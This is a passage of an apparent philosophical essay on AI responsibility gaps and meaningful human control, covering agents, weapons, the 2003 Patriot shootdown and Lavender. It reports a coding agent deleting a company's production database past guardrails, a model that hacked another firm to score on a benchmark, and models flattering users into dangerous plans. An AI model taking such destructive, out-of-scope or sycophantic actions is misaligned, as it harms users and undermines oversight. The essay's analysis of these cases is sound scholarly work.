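| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
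| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis she made with AI |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A private contractor cannot or will not say why its software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern |

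Separating the gaps helps because they need different remedies. For example, a court could order the contractor to open its records, which would help citizens even if nobody deserved blame. The doctor can explain why she relied on the software even if she can't explain how it reached its result.

The manager's case is almost the opposite of the one Matthias described, because she has a responsibility and is neglecting it. If harm follows, her indifference is a reason to blame her. Calling her neglect a "responsibility gap" can wrongly suggest that nobody was responsible.

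Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, because many people each contributed a little. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* goes further and attributes the gaps more to fragmented institutions without clear lines of accountability than to any agency in the machine. This fits the PocketOS case fairly well, since several companies each knew part of what made the deletion possible.

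### The weakest premise

Matthias's second premise, that control requires prediction, is the weakest. "Predict what it will do" can mean predicting a particular act or foreseeing that kind of act. If it means predicting the particular act, the third premise is true of learning machines, but the second is false, because people are often responsible for risks whose exact outcome they could not predict. If it means foreseeing the kind of act, the second premise is plausible, but the third is often false. The argument seems to work only if the phrase changes meaning between the two premises.

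Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. Even if nobody could have predicted the galloping, anyone can foresee that a robot moving around a flat might hit a child, and Sony could have limited the robot's speed without knowing it would gallop.

Matthias comes close to this objection in two footnotes. In one he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter. In the other he dismisses statistics because, even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. This is true, but responsibility does not require a guarantee. An airline that skips inspections is to blame when one of its planes crashes, even though it did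 not know which one would.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies Matthias's idea to people who ask language models for advice. It observes that we can describe a model's general tendencies but cannot easily say why it produced a particular word, and that nobody controls its exact output in a given situation. But the tendencies are usually what matter when judging the company that offers the model. If the company knows that its model flatters users, it has reason to expect that the model will sometimes endorse a dangerous plan.

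*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) turns this into a general rule. Designers who build randomness into a system are at fault for choosing its range of possible outputs, depending on what they knew or should have known about the rare bad ones. In one case the paper discusses, an operator disabled safety controls and told a GPT model only to score well on a security benchmark. The model worked out that the fastest way was to hack another company. The operator may not have expected that particular break-in, but had reason to expect hacking after removing the model's safeguards and giving it a hacking test.

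This leaves the question of how broadly to describe a kind of act. If the kind is "something harmful", everything is foreseeable and blame becomes too easy, but if it includes every detail, nothing is foreseeable. Courts faced the same problem in 1963, when the House of Lords considered a case in which Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole and a boy had knocked one in. Nobody could have expected the explosion that followed, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. Soon afterwards, the Court of Appeal decided against a factory worker who was burned when molten chemicals erupted from a vat after a cover slipped into it. A splash was foreseeable, but the chemical eruption was not. These decisions are hard to reconcile, and cases about AI agents will probably be no easier.

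Some version of the third premise therefore still holds. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that legal responsibility is not absolute and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them. It also reports the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. If a machine does a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, its makers have a real excuse.

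### Employees, children and dogs

People can be to blame for harm even if they failed to predict the particular act that caused it. A haulage firm cannot predict which of its drivers will crash, but we blame the firm if it never checked their licences. Matthias could answer that there is no responsibility gap when an employee causes the harm, because the employee is responsible too.

Small children and animals are a harder test because they cannot answer for themselves. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but is not morally responsible for it. The parent might be, even though they could not have predicted which plate would break. Similarly, the common law traditionally made a dog's owner liable for a bite if the owner knew the dog was inclined to bite people.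 If control required predicting the particular act, nobody would be responsible for what toddlers and dogs do.

A defender of Matthias can reply that we know roughly what toddlers and dogs can do, whereas a new machine may do something no machine has done before. This is a good reply, but it implies that each gap is temporary. The first time a coding agent deletes a company's database, its makers may be able to argue that they could not have foreseen it, but after several reported cases they cannot. New gaps will keep appearing only as long as machines keep causing new kinds of harm, which they may well do as they become more capable.

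*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how we might treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors and later as responsible individuals. The middle stage corresponds to Sparrow's middle region, and the comparison with minors suggests that someone would have to act as the parent, which may be difficult in practice. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that some autonomous agents may have no human operator. Such an agent would be more like a stray dog that somebody once let loose. Failing to find that person doesn't mean that nobody is to blame, though the difference may matter little to the victim.

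### The gap restated for AI agents

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, makes the same argument by elimination about AI agents. The developer and the user cannot predict what the agent will do, and the agent has neither legal personhood nor a guilty mind. Krook also considers the people whom agents can now hire. In February 2026, an agent advertised on the platform RentAHuman for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. If the agent had asked for a parcel of stolen goods instead, the courier might not have known they were stolen. In one of Krook's scenarios, the user asks for something legal and the agent plans the crime, so nobody involved has a guilty mind.

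Krook proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. This proposal weakens the case that no one is to blame, because a user who ignores such a risk may deserve some blame even if they didn't predict the crime.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that a gap must appear once agents are autonomous enough. They consider groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop, and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They require that:

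- only those who helped cause the outcome get a share;
- nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time;
- at least one share is large enough to matter;
- the shares add up to 1.

They measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying the share of its behaviour that comes from its own policy by the share of its beliefs that is independent of its supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest such score in the loop. In their model, there are outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*, so *n* participants can carry at most *n*(1 − *a*) of the responsibility. When *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1 and some responsibility belongs to no one. In their example of a trading system with three participants in the loop, a score of 0.7 lets each carry at most 0.3, so together they carry at most 0.9 and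 at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one.

The limit on shares is a mistake. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The chance of death was one in six, so under the limit the shooter could have at most a sixth of the responsibility, and the other five sixths would belong to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that one can always assign responsibility fully where there is no loop between people and AI agents, but this case involves no AI at all and the limit still leaves most of the responsibility unassigned. A low probability can make a risk more reasonable to take, but it does not reduce the responsibility of someone who should not have taken it. Their tests on 3,000 simulated groups cannot detect this problem because, as the paper acknowledges, they check only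 that the model is consistent with itself.

A smaller gap remains, close to Danaher's point that blame is spread thinly. If Sparrow's aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers, the officer who sent it and the people who approved it may be guilty of recklessness. But none of them decided to kill prisoners, so none of them deserves the blame that a human pilot would. The same is true when careless engineering brings down a bridge and kills a hundred people. Unlike the bridge, though, the aircraft had a reason for what it did, which was that guarding the soldiers would take a lot of resources. The soldiers' families would be facing what looks like murder, when the worst that any person had done was take an unjustified risk.

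## The case that people, organisations or machines can answer for the act

The soldiers' families would still know that an officer had sent the aircraft and that a company had built it. Philosophers who reject the responsibility gap usually start from facts like these. Most hold that the people behind a machine remain responsible for what it does. Others argue that an organisation can be responsible when none of its members is, or that the machine can count as an agent.

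### Machines under supervision

Someone who switches on a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does, even though they could neither predict nor control what it did. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, uses a case like this to argue that unpredictability alone cannot create a responsibility gap. The machine would also have to act independently of people, and he thinks self-driving cars and military robots do not.

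Nyholm distinguishes kinds of agents by what they can do. His example of the simplest kind, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. It pursues a goal and responds to its surroundings. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and may do so under a supervisor who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism of what it did, and can defend its conduct or change it. Nyholm thinks self-driving cars fall just short of responsible agency. They obey traffic rules and defer to a driver or to engineers, but they cannot discuss their reasons with anyone.

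A supervised agent's action can still be its own. When a child chooses to play with her toys while her parents watch, the playing is hers. But if a parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks her work, Nyholm counts the raking as something they do together, because the parent set the goal. A car doesn't choose to go to the supermarket, so its driving is more like the raking. Nyholm also imagines a child robbing a bank with an adult whose idea it was. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible.

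Two crashes in 2016 show who might be in the adult's position. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car, and Tesla stated that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each answer suits a certain kind of case. He holds that the person in the car is responsible if they are supervising it and would take over when necessary, and that the maker's engineers are responsible if they monitor how the car drives and keep updating it to match their own judgement. Tesla's answer is therefore right only if its drivers could in fact supervise the car.

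Nyholm ends with questions for working out which humans are most responsible. He wrote them for cars and military robots, but they also fit a coding agent:

| Question | At PocketOS |
| --- | --- |
| Who was supervising the agent? | The user who set the task |
| Who could start it, take over or stop it? | The user, though hardly within nine seconds; Railway could have delayed the deletion |
| Whose preferences did its way of working follow? | Mainly those of Anthropic, which trained the model, and Anysphere, which built the tool |
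| Who was best placed to watch what it did? | The user for the session, Railway for the request |
| Who understood in general terms how it worked? | Anthropic and Anysphere, and the user to a lesser degree |

Nyholm adds that ownership and job roles matter, so PocketOS is also relevant, as the owner of the data and the token. On his account, then, the agent deleted the database as a junior partner, and people at several companies are responsible.

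*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) accepts that AI systems act under supervision but denies that this makes them anyone's collaborators. A child who joins a robbery at least knows that there is a plan, but it isn't clear that a car knows this. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke 2023) reports that Köhler compares using such a machine to using a trained dog. If Köhler is right, people are still responsible for the machine, as they are for other things they use. His objection therefore affects Nyholm's explanation of why people are responsible more than Nyholm's conclusion that they are.

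A more serious difficulty is that almost every row of the table has a different answer. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, De Jong (2019) objects that worries about gaps remain justified when many people are involved with a machine but are not obviously working together. Railway's engineers and Anysphere's were not working together on a common project. Nyholm had admitted that such cases are very difficult and did not try to settle them.

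Still, responsibility can be hard to divide even when there are people to assign it to. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked the doors, and the captain had no warning light to show they were open. Several people were responsible, though it is hard to say how responsible each one was. Nyholm could say the same about PocketOS. He concedes that a real gap in responsibility might open if people lost control of a machine altogether and could neither stop nor update it. But people had set up the PocketOS agent and could change or withdraw it afterwards.

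### Whether anything is missing

Suppose investigators have identified everyone who was careless, and part of the harm still doesn't seem to be anyone's fault. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that we should not expect to find anyone else. Danaher's later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sets out Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not an appropriate target of blame either, nobody is responsible, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit, just as it would be if lightning brought a tree down on a parked car.

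Tigard also thinks our ordinary practices of assigning responsibility are sufficient. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, quotes him as recommending measures towards designers, programmers or users, or else "forward-looking aims in our interactions with technology". He points out that adults, like machines, often fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions. In the PocketOS case, his approach would mean blaming whoever was careless with the token or the API, welcoming Railway's 48-hour delay as a measure for the future, and treating any remaining harm as bad luck.

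Sparrow denies an assumption behind the second half of the dilemma, because he thinks someone must answer for deliberate killing in war, though nobody thinks this about lightning. Tigard needs a reason to treat an aircraft that picks its victims as more like lightning than like a soldier. Tigard's view is easier to accept for the deleted database, since the rental firms mostly needed their bookings back.

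*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people routinely hold each other responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control, but argues that he doesn't explain what justifies this. Its answer draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think holding people responsible helps make them responsible. Parents scold a child for lying before she fully understands why it was wrong, and the scolding helps her learn. By that standard, it makes sense to demand explanations from AI developers, who can also learn from having to give them.

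*Mele's Digital Zygote* expresses less confidence that ordinary practices will put the right pressure on developers. When nobody can tell how a network produced a result, it is hard to ensure that measures against its designers match the harm it caused. Debugging the network after a failure is sensible, but it does not prevent developers from releasing unsafe products.

### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, agree that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that some harm by machines is blameless, and that blame for the rest is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think there is still a real and related problem, which is that control may be missing.

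Hindriks and Veluwenkamp borrow a standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible when they have guidance control, which roughly means acting from a process of their own that responds to reasons. A driver has it if she would brake on seeing a child in the road. Machines have only causal control, meaning that they make things happen. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp want machines to imitate guidance control well enough to keep their risks morally acceptable. A machine that falls short of this has a control gap.

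This makes it possible to find fault before an accident. Suppose a coding agent deletes live data once in every 10,000 tasks, and a simple approval step would reduce this to once in a million. Leaving out the step creates a control gap from the first day, even if no data has been lost yet. A rare deletion that happens despite the step may be an accident that is nobody's fault.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a low rate of error cannot turn a wrong into an accident. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is still responsible for the wrongs they commit. The comparison is not quite fair, because the employee is a moral agent and the machine probably isn't. But Hindriks and Veluwenkamp still need to say what the acceptable level of risk applies to. The model at PocketOS might have passed any reasonable test in an environment with no stray tokens. The danger came from what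 it was connected to. There was clearly a control gap that weekend, but it lay between several companies' products, and each company could claim that its own part was safe enough.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose holding the user responsible. In their view, people may act freely in society only if they can recognise other people's rights and take the blame for violating them. A machine can do neither, so it has no right to act freely and can only use a right that its user lends it. Under this rule, the PocketOS user would answer for the deletion. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect the rule to make users more careful, which would push companies to build safer machines.

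The rule is simple, but one of their own arguments counts against it. They criticise the idea that anyone who knowingly uses a machine that may go wrong accepts responsibility in advance. They reply that if I take a carefully planned holiday, I'm not responsible for my death in a plane crash just because I knew that planes sometimes crash. The PocketOS user, who asked for routine work and got a deletion, could make a similar argument.

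### Responsible companies with blameless members

After the *Herald* sank, a public inquiry criticised the ferry company at every level. Pettit has used the case to argue that a company can itself be to blame, in addition to its members. He and Christian List set out the theory behind this claim in *Group Agency* (2011). The theory relies on a puzzle about voting.

Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a coding agent. They agree that they should release it if and only if it is reliable and customers can undo its mistakes.

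| | Is it reliable? | Can customers undo its mistakes? | Release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. If the board votes on the two conditions and accepts what follows, it will release the agent even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If there were a third condition and each director doubted a different one, the board would release the agent against the judgement of all three. The company's view would then differ from every director's, and an outsider who wanted to know why the company acted would have to examine how the board combines its votes.

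List (2021) extends the idea to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Companies and some AI systems are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives. List thinks a company can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options in moral terms and can control which one it takes. He argues that an AI system could in principle meet the same conditions. He would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability.

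On this view, we could blame Railway even if none of its employees did anything wrong. Its dashboard delayed deletions but its API did not, and quite possibly nobody at the company decided that they should differ. The PocketOS agent would be responsible only if it could judge its options in moral terms. Its ability to write about rules afterwards is not enough.

But the directors may be less innocent than they appear in the table. They can see how the votes are adding up, and a director who thinks the release would be dangerous can object or resign. Blaming only the company would excuse all three too easily. This objection is weaker for a firm with thousands of employees, where nobody sees all the decisions that together cause a harm.

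List's comparison between companies and AI has another weakness. A company can understand a complaint because its members can read it, feel ashamed and change what the company does. An AI system has no members to do this. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, nothing can be morally responsible unless other people's reactions can affect it physically or mentally, and current machines fail this test. But the chapter allows that groups can be responsible, and a company has no feelings apart from those of its members. If blame makes sense for companies because it can improve their conduct, a machine that responded to good criticism and resisted bad criticism would meet part of the same condition, whether or not it felt anything.

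### Agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set aside the question of what machines feel or understand. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they define an agent by three properties:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its state without an immediate prompt from outside.
- Adaptability: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

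Whether something has these properties depends on what an observer takes into account. One of their examples is MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and coloured beads in the early 1960s. After each game, the operator adds or removes beads to make some moves more likely and others less. Someone who only watches many games sees a player that adapts, but someone who also knows the procedure for the beads sees a machine following a fixed rule, and at that level it isn't an agent. Similarly, the numerical weights of a coding agent's model do not normally change while it works, but what it reads during a task changes what it does next, so to someone watching the session it adapts.

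Floridi and Sanders call an agent a moral agent if it can do moral good or harm, even if it has no mind or free will. They separate responsibility from accountability, by which they mean being the source of a good or bad action. This sense of accountability is closer to attribution than to the duty to explain an outcome. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of something good, but we don't think it is morally responsible. When artificial agents do harm, Floridi and Sanders suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting them.

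In the PocketOS case, they would say that the agent deleted the database, and that its developers should fix the agent or its users should stop using it. This would leave open which people were responsible. It is also natural to say that the agent did it. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, first writes that Crane accidentally deleted his database, then corrects this to say that Crane's agent deleted it.

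Deborah Johnson (2006) objected in *Computer Systems* that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She agrees that they matter morally and are directed towards purposes, but says the purposes come from their designers and users. Moral agency also requires an intention to act, which she thinks computers lack. She thinks we should judge the designer, the computer and the user together, and that it is a mistake to treat the computer as independent of the other two.

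Johnson is right that being the source of a harm does not make a machine morally autonomous. But Floridi and Sanders never claimed that it did, so part of the dispute is over how to use the term "moral agent". Johnson's point about purposes is also harder to apply to AI agents. As far as anyone knows, nobody at PocketOS, Anysphere or Anthropic intended to delete that volume. The agent arrived at the deletion as a means to a goal the user had set.

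"Agent" also has several meanings, which adds to the confusion. An August 2026 article on AIhub draws on Floridi to distinguish moral agents, who have duties, from moral patients, whom others can harm, and concludes that current AI systems are patients at most. By the 2004 definition, many of them are moral agents because they can do harm, whether or not they have duties. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's view that an AI agent is an instrument, not the legal agent of its developer or user.

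Nyholm denied that machines are responsible agents because a car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions. This argument also needs updating, since current AI models can discuss theirs at length. The PocketOS agent listed rules it had broken, and Crane could have argued with it about them. It remains doubtful whether such text describes what produced the action, and whether criticism affects the model after the conversation ends.

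In papers since 2023, Floridi has described AI as agency without intelligence. He argues that engineers have succeeded by finding ways to do tasks without intelligence, often by adapting the environment to the machine. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates inside a sealed box rather than at a sink. In 2025 he added that AI is a new form of agency, alongside those of animals and institutions.

"Without intelligence" is hard to defend as a description of what current models can do, unless intelligence means something like consciousness. But to separate agency from responsibility, Floridi needs only the claim that something can act effectively without being an appropriate target of blame. The PocketOS agent is a plausible example.

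### Agents as decision makers

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked their panel of AI experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". Of the 29 who responded, 72 per cent agreed, 17 per cent disagreed and 10 per cent were neutral, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe wrote up the answers.

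Several of those who agreed were objecting to the idea that agents have moral autonomy. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents deciding things makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. He described the result as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Amit Shah, chief executive of Instalily.ai, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, would not treat them that way when the stakes are high, but thought it might be fine elsewhere.

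The 72 per cent is hard to interpret because the statement could refer to either kind of autonomy. A company that treats its coding agent as autonomous in the engineering sense expects it to take steps nobody listed, and restricts its access accordingly. PocketOS would have benefited from more of this caution. A company that treats the agent as morally autonomous expects it to take the blame, which Chesterman and Shah warned about. Their view and Marwala's could both be right, since his could apply to the first company and theirs to the second.

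An earlier survey of executives has a similar problem. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) reports that 69 per cent thought managers would need new methods to hold AI agents accountable. An executive might agree because they think agents can be accountable, or because agents can't be and managers need another arrangement.

Renieris and colleagues advise organisations to "name a human accountable for every decision", because courts, regulators and boards will want someone to hold responsible. They also recommend governing "the system, not the agent", so that developers, the company using the agent and the people who defined its job share responsibility. SmarterArticles points out a tension between these recommendations. Putting a name on a form is much easier than getting several companies to share responsibility, and a court or a newspaper will look for the name first.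 The named person could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

The two recommendations are compatible if the named person has to explain what happened but is not automatically to blame for it. At PocketOS that person was in effect Crane, who had to face his customers on Saturday morning. He could explain why the token was on a company computer, but not why Railway's API lacked the delay that its dashboard had, or why Cursor's guardrails had not stopped the command, so Railway and Anysphere would each have needed a named person too. All three people could do little more than apologise unless they had the authority to obtain the logs and to stop or restrict the agent.

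## Meaningful human control as a condition on design and use

Authority to stop or restrict a machine is useful only if someone has it before the machine does harm. Campaigners against autonomous weapons turned this into a demand that governments ensure in advance that human control over a weapon would be real and informed. They called this *meaningful human control*. Philosophers and engineers later applied the idea to cars and other machines.

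### What "meaningful" was meant to exclude

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British organisation named after a treaty provision that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In March 2013, the British government promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. The following month, Article 36 published *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which called for international law to require meaningful human control over every attack.

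The government's promise allowed a good deal of automation. A minister repeated it that June in a Commons debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), and added that some defensive weapons could already operate automatically, but that a person always helped to set the limits. By that standard, someone who sets a weapon's limits counts as controlling whatever it later shoots.

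The word "meaningful" was also meant to rule out control by a person who approves attacks without understanding them. Article 36 (2015) told British MPs that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". This left many possible levels of control between a weapon that nobody controls and an attack that someone has fully thought through.

The phrase then spread without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that people could now take it to mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. For example, a navy that can recall a drone at any time has control over the weapon system, even if no one has considered the boat the drone is about to sink.

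### Three tests

The roboticist Noel Sharkey adapted the engineers' levels of automation to the choice of targets and added a verdict on each level.

| Level | Who chooses the target | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person considers a target and then starts the attack | Acceptable, under conditions |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person deliberates properly and may reject them all |
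| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

For level 1, Sharkey requires that the commander be aware of the situation around the target at the time of the attack, have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might hurt, and be able to call it off quickly. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. But levels 2 and 3 can be hard to tell apart in practice. An officer who hurries down a list approving every name is no better able to judge each target than one who receives the names one at a time. Sharkey's conditions on deliberation therefore matter more than the level numbers.

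Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a less demanding test in 2015, in a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

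Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that accounted for how people already use weapons, many of which nobody can steer after launch. Suppose a crew fires a homing missile at a warship they identified ten minutes ago and can no longer see. If the missile is well tested and the sea around the ship was empty, the attack could pass their test. It would fail Sharkey's test because the crew no longer knows what is happening around the target.

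The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" instead of "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise such judgment. American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without controlling it at the moment of attack.

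As an article on the legal site Lawfare points out, the directive mainly determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials. It bans no type of weapon, although many people believe it bans autonomous ones. Such reviews may be rare. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

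### Tracking and tracing

All three tests concentrate on commanders and operators. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asked what control is and where it might be found in the whole chain of design and use. They began with Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, in which the process that responds to reasons is inside one person, and extended the idea to everything that leads to the outcome, including software, sensors, procedures and several people. They then set two conditions, both necessary.

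The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is how the system would behave if those facts were different. A weapon tracks its users' reason for sparing civilians only if it would hold fire when civilians were present. Hitting the right target on an empty road does not establish this, because a weapon that ignored civilians would do the same.

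The second condition is *tracing*, which here is a requirement on design rather than a way of assigning blame afterwards, as it was with the drunk driver. It must always be possible to trace an outcome to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation". That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that people may justifiably blame them for those effects because of their role. An engineer who knows a weapon's faults but has no reason to think she is responsible for the people it harms meets only half of the condition.

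Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls. A ship's automatic anti-missile gun could satisfy both if it reliably fires only at missiles and the captain who switches it on knows its limits and accepts responsibility for it.

### A Patriot crew in 2003

People can also be at the controls and meet neither condition. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American crew operating a Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen.

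Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, covering types from around the world when they should have been based on the threat from Iraq. The jet's electronic identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on generic threats, with little on how to recognise a false alarm.

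Everyone involved had reason to destroy missiles and spare allied aircraft. But the software and the crew responded to a missile-like flight path and the absence of a signal. An allied jet with a broken transmitter could produce both, so the system did not track the difference between missiles and allied aircraft.

Tracing fails for the crew, because they were not equipped to understand how the classification might go wrong. It is less clear whether it fails for the whole system. The Defense Science Board later reported that Patriot's identification equipment had already performed poorly in many exercises, so some people could have known about that part of the problem. But the inquiry found causes in design, training, doctrine and communications, and it is hard to find anyone in its account who both understood the danger and had reason to feel responsible for it.

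The agent at PocketOS fails both conditions more plainly. It responded to the user's wish to get the work done but not to the company's obvious reason for keeping its database. Tracing fails if nobody knew both where the token was and what it could do, which seems quite possible. The failure began before any deletion, on the day PocketOS first used the agent where it could reach the token, and in this it resembles one of Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's control gaps.

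### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known evidence that human approval can be nominal comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. The officers said that the army approved wide use of its lists after a sample check found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

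The Israeli army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the army's directives.

These accounts conflict about what Lavender is, but less about how people used it. An army may require independent verification, and its analysts may still spend only twenty seconds on each name when they have dozens to get through. Neither the testimony of six anonymous officers nor the existence of a written rule is enough to establish how often analysts verified names independently. The army's records could help, especially if they show how often analysts rejected a name. For example, if one name in ten was wrong and analysts rejected one name in a hundred, their review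 caught at most a tenth of the errors.

If the officers are right, the analysts were at Sharkey's level 3 and failed Horowitz and Scharre's first component, because their decisions were conscious but barely informed. The tracing condition may well be met, however. Whoever accepted the lists knowing that about a tenth of the names were wrong understood the system fairly well, and an officer who approves a bombing policy almost certainly knows that others may blame them for the deaths. Tracing therefore leads to the people who set the policy before it leads to the analyst.

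Tracking is harder to apply because it depends on whose reasons count. If commanders wanted many targets quickly and were willing to accept mistakes, Lavender served their reasons well. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven can answer that they wrote of *relevant moral* reasons, which include the duty to spare civilians whether or not a commander cares about it. This is a good answer, but it means we can't tell whether a system is under meaningful human control until we settle which reasons should guide it. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to make this more manageable by ordering reasons from immediate ones, such as a driver's intention to turn left, to distant ones, such as society's interest in safe roads. The ordering helps designers ask whose reasons a system follows, but doesn't establish which reasons should take priority when they conflict.

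### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Governments that disagree on most other questions about autonomous weapons support meaningful human control, and critics suspect they do so because each can interpret the phrase to permit its own weapons. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made a version of this point in 2016. An inspector could not reject a weapon using the phrase alone, because the weapon's owner would only have to show that some person was involved somewhere.

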